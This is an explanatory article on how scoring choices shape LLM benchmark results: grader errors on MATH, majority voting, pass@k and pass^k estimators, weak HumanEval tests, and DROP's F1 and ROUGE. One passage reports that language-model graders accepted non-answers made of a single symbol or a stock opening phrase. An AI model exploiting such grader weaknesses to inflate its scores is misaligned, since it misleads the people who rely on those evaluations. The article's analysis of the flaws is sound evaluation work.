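If each grader's error rates were the same for every model, a model that solves 80% of the problems would score 72% with the rule-based grader and 74% with the language-model grader, so the choice of grader would hardly matter for it. A model that solves 30% would score 27% with the rule-based grader and 49% with the language-model grader. The language-model grader would therefore shrink the true gap between the two models from 50 points to 25.

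Those figures are for one model, and others do much better. Some of the graders that Huang and colleagues tested were trained to grade answers. The best of these reached an average precision of 90% and a recall of 86% on answers that Math-Verify had not accepted. But language models can also accept answers that contain no solution. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which the "answer" was only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted such answers 80.6% of the time and OpenAI's o1 6.0% of the time.

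A sensible compromise is to run the rule-based grader first and send only the answers it rejects to a language model. When Huang and colleagues tried this, recall rose by about 3 points and precision stayed above 98%. Epoch AI scores answers separately with text clean-up, SymPy and a Gemini model, and uses the Gemini verdicts in its charts unless it says otherwise. Running several graders on the same answers takes little compute compared with generating them, and it shows how much a score depends on the grader.

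Rules alone are inadequate for subjects with less uniform answers. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a Gemini model judged 50,000 answers from many fields to be correct. A grader based on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of them, while a language model trained for grading accepted 78.7%.

### Three tests called MATH

Even with a perfect grader, MATH scores can come from different sets of problems. The full test set has 5,000 problems. MATH-500 is a subset of 500 that OpenAI researchers picked at random in 2023 so that they could train on the other 4,500. The level-5 subset contains the 1,324 hardest problems.

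Because MATH-500 is a random sample of the full test, a model should score about the same on both, unless its developer has also trained it on the other 4,500 problems, which make up nine tenths of the full test. Scores on the level-5 subset can differ widely from scores on the full test. A model that solves 60% of level-5 problems and 90% of the rest scores 60% on the subset and 82% on the full test.

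Reuel and colleagues traced GPT-5's score of 0.994 "on MATH" to MATH-500, where it means 497 correct answers out of 500. The same score would be more impressive on the level-5 subset.

Developers also report scores from the two tests together. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of evaluation code and results, lists 76.6% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and 96.4% for o1 in a single column headed "MATH". According to a footnote, OpenAI used MATH-500 for "anything on or after o1", so GPT-4o's score is for 5,000 problems and o1's is for 500. Most of that 20-point difference must be real, given how the 500 were chosen. But it's unclear from the footnote which test OpenAI used for GPT-4.1, which was released after o1 but belongs to a different series.

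The full dataset has also become harder to get. According to *MATH*, a documentation page in the UK government's collection of evaluation software, it disappeared from Hugging Face in January 2025 after a copyright complaint from The Art of Problem Solving.

### Voting among many answers

A developer can also have the model answer each problem many times and submit the most common answer. This is called majority voting, and maj@k is its accuracy with k samples per problem. Minerva's 62-billion-parameter version scored 27.6% on MATH with one answer per problem and 43.4% with a vote among 256. Lewkowycz and colleagues say voting helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong and few to get it right, so wrong answers tend to split the vote.

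Voting lowers accuracy when the wrong answers agree with each other. In an invented example, a model has a 40% chance of solving each of two problems in a single attempt.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the correct answer | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong answers | Six, with a 10% chance each | One, with a 60% chance |
| Accuracy of one sample | 40% | 40% |
| Accuracy of a vote among 5 (ties broken at random) | 60% | 32% |
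| Accuracy of a vote among very many | 100% | 0% |

*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) shows that, with enough samples, the vote is right only if the correct answer is the model's single most likely one. More samples therefore help on some problems and hurt on others, and the effect on the benchmark score depends on the mix of problems. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) analyzes questions with two possible answers. In one case, the model has an 80% chance of being right on three fifths of the questions and a 30% chance on the rest. Its accuracy is 60.0% with one sample, 62.4% with three and 63.0% with five, then falls back to 60% with very many samples. A developer who tried several numbers of samples and published the best score would report a gain that disappears when more samples are used.

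Voting also requires judging whether answers are equal, because the software must decide which ones to count together. If five samples end in 1/2, 0.5, 50%, 3 and 3, a program that compares strings picks 3, while one that recognizes equal numbers picks 1/2.

When the majority vote is wrong, the correct answer is often among the other samples. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) sampled 16 responses from each of three models on 150 questions. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, but at least one of the 16 responses was correct 87.7% of the time. The gap was far larger for Minerva, which scored 43.4% by majority vote over 256 samples and 84.5% under pass@k, which requires only one of the 256 to be correct. Lewkowycz and colleagues preferred voting as a metric partly because some of the correct answers that pass@k counted were reached by faulty reasoning.

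## HumanEval: passing tests within k attempts

HumanEval checks a model's code by running it against tests, not by matching its text to an answer key. Each of the 164 problems gives the opening line of a Python function and a docstring describing what the function should do. A program counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's tests, and problems have 7.7 tests on average. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because Codex had been trained on much of GitHub, where solutions to many existing problems were public.

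For *PythonSaga* (Yadav, Beniwal and Singh, 2024), five computer science postgraduates reviewed every HumanEval problem and, by majority vote, rated 84.8% of them easy and only one hard. Five basic concepts, such as mathematics and simple data structures, covered 72.1% of the problems. A high HumanEval score therefore shows that a model can write short, simple functions.

Chen and colleagues judged each program by running it, which is more reliable than comparing its text with a reference program. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, makes that comparison by counting the word sequences that two texts share. Suppose the reference adds up a list of numbers with a loop. A copy of the loop that skips the first number is wrong, but it shares far more text with the reference than the correct one-line program `return sum(numbers)` does. When Chen and colleagues calculated BLEU scores for Codex's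 programs, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher.

### Calculating pass@k

A model can write many different programs for the same problem, so evaluators have to decide how many attempts it gets. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. If a model solves a problem in one attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues gave Codex's single-attempt probabilities for three HumanEval problems, and the other values in this table follow from the formula.

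| Problem | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every number in a list | 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Add up the odd numbers in even positions | 17% | 84% | almost 100% |
| Decode a string that another function has encoded | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from samples. The simplest way is to generate k programs per problem and count the problems where at least one passes, but the result can vary a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead generated more than k programs per problem, n = 200, and counted the number c that passed. They then calculated the probability that k of those programs, chosen at random, would include at least one that passed.

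There are C(n, k) ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. This gives the estimator:

pass@k = mean over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem, 3 of them pass, and k is 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 possible selections of 5 programs, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures. The pass@5 estimate is 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.917. Drawing the programs one at a time gives the same result, because the probability that all five fail is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6 = 1/12, which equals 21/252.

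Using 3/10 as p in the first formula gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832. But this calculation assumes that each program is put back before the next is drawn, so it can count one failed program as several failed attempts.

The lower figure isn't necessarily further from the truth for this one problem, since the true pass@5 would be 0.832 if p really were 30%. But the formula that produces it gives estimates that are too low on average. In the smallest example, a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and we take two samples with k = 2. The true pass@2 is 75%.

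| Programs that pass | How often this happens | Estimator | Tempting formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 of 2 | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| 2 of 2 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 75% | 62.5% |

The estimator is right on average because it averages over every selection of k programs from the n, and each selection is equivalent to k independent attempts. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, underestimates pass@k on average. This bias shrinks as n grows, so a team that uses the formula and draws more samples gets a higher score for the same model. Chen and colleagues found that the bias had not fully disappeared when n was more than five times k. With their settings of n = 200 and k = 100, a problem that a model solves 1% of the time has a true pass@100 of 63%, while the simpler formula averages 55%. For k = 1, both formulas reduce to c/n, the fraction of programs that pass,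 and the number of samples affects only how much the score varies between runs.

### What a hundred attempts measure

Codex's score rose by more than 40 points as k increased, from 28.8% with one sample to 70.2% with 100, according to the abstract of Chen and colleagues' paper. A table in the paper gives 46.8% for pass@10 and 72.3% for pass@100.

A pass@100 score assumes that someone can tell which of the 100 programs is right. Chen and colleagues compare this to having an oracle that already knows the tests. An autocomplete tool, for example, has no such oracle, because it has no tests to run and should show the user a single suggestion. They measured the difference with Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. Generating 100 programs and choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token raised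 this to 44.5%. Using the tests to choose raised it to 77.5%, so most of the gain from 100 attempts depended on having the tests.

This makes pass@k a reasonable metric for programmers who have good tests and can generate many attempts, but it greatly overstates how often a single answer is correct. Majority voting, as used on MATH, also takes many samples, but it needs no tests to choose among them.

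### Temperature and the several kinds of pass@1

The best temperature depends on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. At a low temperature, a model writes much the same program each time, so if it fails a problem once, it will probably fail it a hundred times. A higher temperature produces more varied programs, and although more of them are wrong, pass@100 requires only one to be right.

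Suppose that at a low temperature a model always solves three problems out of ten and never the other seven, while at a high temperature each attempt has a 20% chance of solving any given problem. Its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 30% at the low temperature, but 20% and 89% at the high one. A developer who publishes the best score for each k would report a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@10 of 89%, although neither temperature gives both.

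Researchers have often published scores this way. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, generated 200 programs per problem at each of four temperatures and reported the best result for each k. They also reported a second kind of pass@1 using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and so produces one program per problem. The table shows four of their 26 models.

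| Model | pass@1, greedy | pass@1, sampled | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 61.6% | 85.2% | 94.5% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 69.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 71.6% | 90.5% | 96.2% |
| Code Llama 34B | 51.8% | 52.0% | 82.4% | 95.0% |

On pass@1, WizardCoder-CodeLlama is 2 points ahead of Phind-CodeLlama with greedy decoding but 10 points behind with sampling. WizardCoder-CodeLlama's gap between the two methods is unusual, since most of the 26 models' sampled scores were within about 2 points of their greedy scores. Code Llama 34B trails WizardCoder-CodeLlama by almost 10 points with one sample but leads by half a point with 100, when both are close to the maximum score. ChatGPT's sampled scores aren't quite comparable with the others, because Liu and colleagues ran it only at a temperature of 0.8, which probably lowered its pass@1.

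Scores vary further between papers. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (Zheng, Ning and colleagues, 2024) lists two sets of published HumanEval results for InCoder-1.3B, an open model. One paper reported a pass@1 of 8.9% and the other 11.1%. The paper with the lower pass@1 reported the higher pass@100, 25.6% compared with 24.2%. A higher temperature would produce that pattern, but the survey's table doesn't list temperatures. Liu and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 10.0% with sampling and 12.2% with greedy decoding, so the model has at least four pass@1 scores.

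The differences are larger for GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues list two scores for it, 67% from OpenAI and 82% from another paper, while Liu and colleagues measured 88.4% with greedy decoding. Updates to the model may explain some of this rise, but outsiders can't separate their effect from that of changes in the test conditions. The survey's pass@1 column also includes 94.4% for LATS, a scaffold built on GPT-4.

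Greedy decoding is still in use. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) defines pass@k in terms of independent samples, then reports pass@1 from one deterministically generated program per problem. This choice is legitimate, and the paper states it. Readers can't tell which of the kinds above a pass@1 score is unless its source gives the temperature, how it was chosen and the number of samples.

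### The tests are part of the metric

A program counts as correct on HumanEval if it passes a handful of tests. One problem asks for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote a program that sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a Python data type that doesn't preserve order. On HumanEval's inputs the numbers came out in the right order anyway, so the program passed. It failed when Liu and colleagues used the list 6, 8, 1 for both inputs.

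EvalPlus, software that generates extra tests, exposed this failure. It first gives ChatGPT the reference solution and prompts it for difficult inputs, which produces about 30 per problem. It then makes many small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. Finally, it runs the model's program and the reference solution on each input and compares the results. The enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per problem.

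Because this method takes the reference solution's output as the right answer, Liu and colleagues had to check the reference solutions first. They found defects in 18 of them, or 11%. One, meant to check whether dates were valid, rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. HumanEval's own tests had not exposed the mistake.

The extra tests lowered almost every score. With greedy decoding, GPT-4 fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT from 73.2% to 63.4%. Across all the models, sampled pass@1 fell by up to 19.3% and pass@100 by up to 28.9%, relative to the original scores. Weak tests can inflate scores more when k is larger, since each attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass. If a model never solves a problem but 5% of its programs pass the tests, its pass@100 on that problem is 99%. Strong models lost less at k = 100 than at k = 1, probably because a hundred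 attempts usually included a correct program. Code Llama 34B, for example, lost 8.9 points on sampled pass@1 and 5.6 on pass@100.

The ranking also changed. With greedy decoding, Phind-CodeLlama was 2 points behind ChatGPT on HumanEval but almost 4 points ahead on HumanEval+, where it scored 67.1%. WizardCoder-CodeLlama went from level with ChatGPT to about 1 point ahead.

The choice of tests mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues also made a small version with about 16 tests per problem, chosen partly because they had caught other models' wrong programs. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it, only 2 points above its score with 764 tests and 10 points below its score on the original benchmark. Counts of the original tests also vary. Liu and colleagues report an average of 9.6 per problem because they counted every random check in four problems that have more than 100 each. Without those checks,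 their average is 7.3, close to Chen and colleagues' 7.7.

*CodeChat-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for revising code over several turns of conversation, takes some of its problems from HumanEval and checks programs with EvalPlus's larger test suite, because the default tests might accept incorrect ones. Tests can also reject reasonable programs. Liu and colleagues point out that some problem descriptions don't say which inputs are allowed or how the function should handle errors, so a model can follow the description and still fail.

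### When every attempt has to succeed

A programmer can discard 99 bad programs and keep the good one. An airline can't do the same when its software agent cancels the wrong booking. For this kind of work, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts succeed. Its estimator counts the selections that contain only successes:

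pass^k = mean over tasks of [C(c, k) / C(n, k)]

In the earlier example, 3 of 10 programs passed, which gives a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@5 of 91.7%. The pass^5 is 0% because any five of those programs include at least two that failed.

An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task succeeds twice in a row 81% of the time, five times in a row 59% of the time and ten times in a row 35% of the time. Its pass@2 is 99%. Another agent might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth. Its pass@1 is also 90%, but its pass^k stays at 90% for every k. The second agent is easier to work with because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

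Real agents fall in between. On τ-bench's retail tasks, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time in 2024 and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If its chance had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have almost always succeeded on some tasks.

Both estimators assume that one attempt doesn't affect the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this holds only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. An agent that has already refunded an order can't be tested fairly on refunding it again. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) therefore reset their databases before every attempt. They tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, with 20 attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and completed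 47.5% of the tasks on all 20. Kimi-K3 succeeded on 57.4% of attempts, 9 points lower, and completed 17.6% of the tasks on all 20, 30 points lower. Qwen3.8-27B had a pass@20 of 89.4%, a pass@1 of 51.7% and a pass^20 of 10.9%. A developer could truthfully publish any of these three numbers as the model's success rate.

Inconsistency also affects the best models on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues sampled six answers to each question and calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total.

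| Model | One answer | Four answers to one question, all correct | All 16 answers in a group correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 93.7% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% with one answer and averaged 86% on the strictest measure. Most of that drop comes from the variants rather than repetition. Asking the same question four times lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 0.3 points, because it tended to get the same few questions wrong every time. Requiring correct answers to all four variants lowered it by another 5 points. The strictest measure also widened the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 from 6.6 to 29.4 points and put Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol.

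Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had answered wrongly, so the 86% isn't an estimate of how reliable these models are in everyday use. People working without tools got 90.8% right on a single try at one question from each group, but Kelly and colleagues didn't test whether the same person would get all 16 right.

Strict metrics also magnify the effects of small scoring decisions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its attempts, which Kelly and colleagues counted as failures. Counting those refusals and the few answers cut off by a length limit as correct would have raised its score for whole groups from 63.0% to 67.4%.

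Some papers call this kind of metric "consistency", a name that doesn't specify k. Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, tested models on 100 brainteasers and defined consistency as the share of questions that a model answered correctly in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 had higher accuracy than GPT-5.4 (74.3% vs. 70.7%) but lower consistency (58% vs. 63%). Tang reports ten runs per question in the text, but the results table counts 300 answers per model, which would be three runs per question. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would have a consistency of 73% over three runs and 35% over ten.

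## DROP: word overlap measured by F1

DROP's software compares the words of a model's answer with those of a reference answer and gives partial credit when only some match. It compares words because a name or a date can't be tested by running it, as HumanEval's software tests a program.

Dua and colleagues built DROP from about 7,000 Wikipedia passages. They chose passages full of numbers, which made it easy to ask hard questions, and many were history articles or summaries of American football games. As crowd workers wrote questions, an older reading comprehension system called BiDAF tried to answer them, and the workers could submit only the questions it got wrong. One question asks how many dollars above its high estimate of $12 million a painting sold for. The passage gives the sale price as $16.3 million, so the answer is 4300000, but BiDAF copied out "$16.3 million". Another question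 asks which kicker kicked the most field goals, so the reader has to find every field goal, count them for each kicker and compare the totals.

An answer can be a number, a date, or one or more spans, which are stretches of text copied from the passage or the question. In DROP's development set, 62% of the answers are numbers, 32% are single spans, 5% are multiple spans and fewer than 2% are dates.

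### From words to a score

Dua and colleagues started from the F1 score of SQuAD, an earlier reading comprehension benchmark, and added rules for numbers and for answers with several parts. The software handles each question as follows.

1. It cleans up both texts. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a blog post about DROP's scoring, lists the main operations: splitting the text at spaces and hyphens, removing punctuation, writing every number in the same form (so "10" becomes "10.0") and removing articles.
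2. It turns each text into a bag of words, which ignores their order.
3. It calculates precision and recall from the number of words that the two bags share, and combines them into F1.
4. If the numbers in the two texts disagree, it sets F1 to 0, however many other words match.
5. If the answer has several parts, it pairs them with the parts of the reference, starting with the best matches, and averages the F1 scores.
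6. If there are several reference answers, it keeps the highest score.

The benchmark score is the mean over all questions.

One of the questions that Dua and colleagues collected asks who scored the first touchdown in a game between the Oakland Raiders and the Houston Texans. The reference is "Chaz Schilens". Suppose a model answers "Chaz Schilens scored the first touchdown". After the clean-up removes "the", five words remain, and two of them are in the reference. Precision is 2/5 = 0.4 and recall is 2/2 = 1:

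F1 = 2 × 0.4 × 1 / (0.4 + 1) ≈ 0.57

Exact match is 0. A model that gave only the name would score 1 on both metrics, so F1 penalizes a correct answer for being wordy. If the reference has r different words and a correct answer contains them plus w others, F1 is 2r / (2r + w). A ten-word answer that contains a one-word reference scores 0.18.

The touchdown question also shows the effect of taking the best match. Two more people answered it to provide extra references. One wrote "Chaz Schilens" and the other wrote "JaMarcus Russell", the quarterback who threw the pass, so a model gets full marks for either name. Dua and colleagues collected at least two extra answers for every development and test question. People agreed less often on spans than on numbers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 for spans and 0.81 for numbers, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Partial credit makes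 sense for spans, because "Mueller" may be as good an answer as "Don Mueller".

In 2019, the choice between F1 and exact match made little difference to overall scores. Exact match was about 3 points lower than F1 for NAQANet, the best system that Dua and colleagues built, and about 2 points lower for human experts. The gaps are small because most answers are numbers, which rarely get partial credit. On the development set, NAQANet had an F1 of 44.2% and an exact match of 44.0% for numbers, compared with 64.6% and 58.2% for single spans. For answers with several spans, its F1 was 17.1% and its exact match was 0, because it could give only one span. NAQANet and the other systems of the time copied a span or calculated a number, so they never put the answer in a sentence of their own, as a chatbot does.

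### Details that only the code shows

The paper doesn't specify whether a repeated word counts twice. The answer is in *tatqa_metric.py*, a script that adapts DROP's scoring code to TAT-QA, a benchmark of questions about tables and text. The script stores each bag of words as a set, which can contain a word only once, so repeats don't count. SQuAD's F1 does count them. If the reference is "Castile" and a model writes "Castile Castile Castile", DROP's method gives an F1 of 1, while SQuAD's gives 0.5 because only one of the three words can be matched to the reference.

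The table shows the results of applying the script's functions to questions from Dua and colleagues' paper, with one reference answer per question. These results are with the check for disagreeing numbers turned on, as in DROP, although TAT-QA's developers had turned it off.

| Reference | Model's answer | Is it right? | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castile | Castile Castile Castile | Yes | 0 | 1.00 |
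| 3 March 1992 | 2 March 1992 | No | 0 | 0.67 |
| Chaz Schilens | Chaz Schilens scored the first touchdown | Yes | 0 | 0.57 |
| Kavadarci; Negotino; Vatasha | Kavadarci, Negotino and Vatasha | Yes | 0 | 0.13 |
| 4300000 | 4.3 million | Yes | 0 | 0 |

BiDAF actually gave the wrong date as its answer, and that answer scores higher than the correct sentence about Schilens. Under the paper's rule, it should get 0 because 2 and 3 don't match. But the code requires only that the two texts share at least one number, and both contain 1992.

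The three villages score badly for a different reason. The official scorer, documented in the AllenNLP software library, accepts either one string or a list of strings. It gives a list of the three villages an F1 of 1, but it treats the sentence a language model would naturally write as a single string. That string matches one village with an F1 of 0.4, the other two villages get 0, and the average is 0.13. A list that names only two of the villages would get 0.67.

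The script also pairs the parts differently from the paper. It chooses the pairing with the highest total score, while the paper describes a greedy method that takes the best remaining match each time. The script's score is therefore always equal to or higher than the score the greedy method would give.

A perfect match doesn't show how a system found its answer either. By 2021, the best systems on DROP's leaderboard were close to human scores. But Al-Negheimish et al. (2021) ran a controlled study of several of the top designs and concluded that the standard metrics could not measure progress in numerical reasoning.

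### Other metrics called F1

Papers also use "F1" for metrics that don't measure shared words. In classification, where a model assigns each item to a class, precision for the class "spam" is the share of emails labelled as spam that are spam, and recall is the share of spam emails that the model labelled as spam. Macro-F1 and micro-F1 are two common ways to get a single score for several classes. Macro-F1 is the mean of the classes' F1 scores, counting each class equally. Micro-F1 is calculated from the total numbers of correct and incorrect decisions across all classes.

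Macro-F1 and micro-F1 can differ widely. Suppose 90 of 100 emails are normal and 10 are spam, and a filter labels all of them as normal. F1 is 0.95 for the normal class and 0 for spam, so macro-F1 is 0.47. Micro-F1 is 0.90, the same as accuracy. OpenMMLab's *f1 score*, part of an open-source evaluation library, offers both and uses micro-F1 by default.

Dua and colleagues call their metric "macro-averaged" F1, which adds to the confusion because DROP has no classes to average over. They mean that each question counts equally in the average.

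A benchmark can have two F1 scores. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and the model must also identify the sentences that support its answer. The scoring script, *hotpot evaluate v1*, calculates one F1 from the words of the answer and another from the list of supporting sentences, where each sentence counts as a single item, like each country in the earlier five-country example. ROUGE also has an F-score based on overlapping words, with its own counting rules.

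### The failure on the Open LLM Leaderboard

In 2023, Hugging Face added DROP to its Open LLM Leaderboard, using EleutherAI's evaluation harness. Most models had an F1 below 10 out of 100, regardless of their quality. Hugging Face had expected models with high averages on the leaderboard's original four benchmarks, which included MMLU, to do well on DROP too, but only a few did.

The first cause was in the number clean-up. The prompt contained solved examples, each with a passage, a question and an answer. A model that had learned this pattern wrote its answer, left a blank line and started a new passage. In one case the reference answer was "10", and the model wrote "10", two line breaks and then "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360".

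The clean-up split text at spaces and hyphens but not at line breaks, so it treated "10", the line breaks and "Passage:" as a single word. Since that word was not a number, the software left its "10" unchanged, while the "10" in the reference became "10.0". A later step turned the line breaks into spaces, but the software had already converted the numbers. It compared "10" with "10.0", found no match and gave the correct answer a score of 0.

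Fixing this bug alone would have raised the F1 only to 0.22, because the model's text still contained seven other words after the clean-up.

Researchers from Zeno, a company that makes tools for examining model outputs, then looked at five models. Falcon-180B and Mistral-7B had done worse than expected, Yi-34B and Tigerbot-70B had done well, and XGLM-7.5B was in between. The researchers found that no model had got any decimal answers right, and that good models that wrote long answers had lower F1 scores.

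Hugging Face traced both problems to the harness's use of a full stop as the end marker, the character at which it stopped a model's output. A model that was about to write "12.25" was therefore cut off at "12", which counts as a different number. A model that answered correctly and then began inventing another passage kept writing until the end of that passage's first sentence. If the correct answer is a two-word name and the invented sentence adds 40 different words, F1 is 4/44, or 0.09. Models that imitated the examples better were therefore more likely to lose points.

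As a quick test, Hugging Face cut the existing outputs at the first line break and scored them again. The new DROP scores agreed well with the models' results on the other benchmarks. This was only an approximation, because rescoring could not restore the digits missing from decimals.

Hugging Face concluded that correcting the scores would mean rerunning more than half of the examples. In 10% of cases, the reference was a decimal and the harness had cut the model off after it wrote the beginning of the right answer. Of the remaining outputs, 40% ended in a number that the harness might have cut short, and the clean-up bug had spoiled others. The update that added DROP and two other benchmarks had already taken eight years of GPU time, much of it for DROP.

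Before committing more resources, Hugging Face and EleutherAI reviewed the code and found that the harness followed the official DROP code very strictly, so copying it more closely would not have helped. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard pending a new version of the scoring.

The official code probably worked well enough for the systems of 2019, which copied a span or calculated a number, so their answers didn't run on into another passage. They needed no end marker because they didn't write text one token at a time. The problems appeared when people applied the same rules to models that do write this way, which shows that code everyone uses isn't necessarily correct.

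In *drop score unreproducable in local server*, a discussion thread on the leaderboard's site, a user reported that a DROP run on their own computer gave an F1 of 0.206 when the software processed two questions at a time and 0.146 when it processed eight. The leaderboard's staff replied that they always processed one at a time, that the number processed at once was known to affect scores based on generated text, and that they were removing DROP anyway.

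According to EleutherAI's *Releases*, version 0.4.0 of the harness had a separate end-marker bug that sometimes cut off models' outputs too early, which the next release fixed.

### DROP scores since 2023

Developers kept reporting DROP scores for a while. OpenAI's simple-evals collection lists F1 scores for OpenAI's models from 2023 to 2025, measured with three solved examples in the prompt. The table compares some of these scores with the same models' MMLU scores.

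| Model | MMLU | DROP (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 91.8% | 90.2% |
| o3, high effort | 93.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 86.7% | 86.0% |
| o3, low effort | 92.8% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87.5% | 81.0% |
| o3, default effort | 92.9% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 79.4% |

The three GPT-4.1 models rank in opposite orders on MMLU and DROP, with nano, the smallest and weakest, first on DROP. Changing o3's effort setting shifts its MMLU score by half a point and its DROP score by 9 points, and o3 scores lower on DROP at the default setting than at low or high.

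In a footnote, OpenAI says it believes DROP is saturated for its newer models and reports the scores for completeness. That would be an unusual kind of saturation, since o3 at its default setting scores almost 16 points below the human experts' 96.4%. GPT-4.1 also scores lower than its own smallest version. Part of the score probably depends on how closely a model's wording matches the reference, which would explain these gaps better than differences in reading comprehension. We can't tell from these totals how large that part is.

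The same table gives 87.1% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 8 points above GPT-4.1's score. OpenAI copied that figure from elsewhere and lists the prompt as "unknown", so the gap is weak evidence of which model reads better.

Newer evaluation software avoids the worst of the 2023 problems by requiring the answer in a set place. EvalScope, an open-source harness, gives the model three solved examples from DROP, prompts it to think step by step, and requires a last line that begins with "Answer:". It reports both exact match and F1. If the software scores only what follows "Answer:", the model can reason at length without losing points for the extra words, though the answer itself still has to be short.

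The UK government's collection of evaluation software still includes DROP, and its maintainers last updated the test in February 2026. They took their prompts from OpenAI's simple-evals but report "simple accuracy" instead of F1. The software's DROP scores therefore use a different metric from those in OpenAI's table, even though both are percentages and the prompts are similar.

OpenAI stopped adding new models to simple-evals in July 2025, but a few other developers still publish DROP scores. Codesota, a website that tracks published results, lists an F1 of 82.3% for HRM-Text-1B, a 2026 model, which would put it above GPT-4.1. The site's top-ranked score is 87.8%, for MiniMax-Text-01 from 2025. It marks both scores as unverified, and both are lower than OpenAI's 90.2% for o1.

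## ROUGE: overlap between a summary and a reference

Two people can summarize the same article well in quite different words, so a program can't grade a summary with an answer key or tests. Having people rate summaries is slow. Lin estimated in *ROUGE* (2004) that even a simple human evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a yearly comparison of summarization systems, would take over 3,000 hours. Lin's ROUGE software (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) instead counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person.

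### Three scores for one sentence

ROUGE-N compares n-grams, which are sequences of n neighbouring words. ROUGE-1 compares single words and ROUGE-2 compares pairs.

recall = shared n-grams / n-grams in the reference

precision = shared n-grams / n-grams in the summary

F1 is again the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If an n-gram is repeated, its number of matches is the smaller of its counts in the two texts, as in SQuAD's F1 but not in DROP's.

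ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words, not necessarily adjacent, that occur in the same order in both the summary and the reference. Recall is the LCS length divided by the number of words in the reference, and precision is the LCS length divided by the number of words in the summary.

Suppose the reference is "The flood damaged two bridges on Monday" (seven words) and a model writes "On Monday the flooding damaged bridges" (six words).

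- ROUGE-1: the texts share five words ("on", "Monday", "the", "damaged" and "bridges"). Recall is 5/7 ≈ 0.71, precision is 5/6 ≈ 0.83 and F1 is 0.77.
- ROUGE-2: the reference has six pairs of words and the summary has five, but they share only "on Monday". Recall is 1/6 ≈ 0.17, precision is 1/5 = 0.20 and F1 is 0.18.
- ROUGE-L: the LCS is "the damaged bridges", which has three words. "On Monday" can't be added, because it comes first in one text and last in the other. Recall is 3/7 ≈ 0.43, precision is 3/6 = 0.50 and F1 is 0.46.

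Papers usually multiply these scores by 100, so the same accurate sentence could have a "ROUGE score" of 77, 18 or 46.

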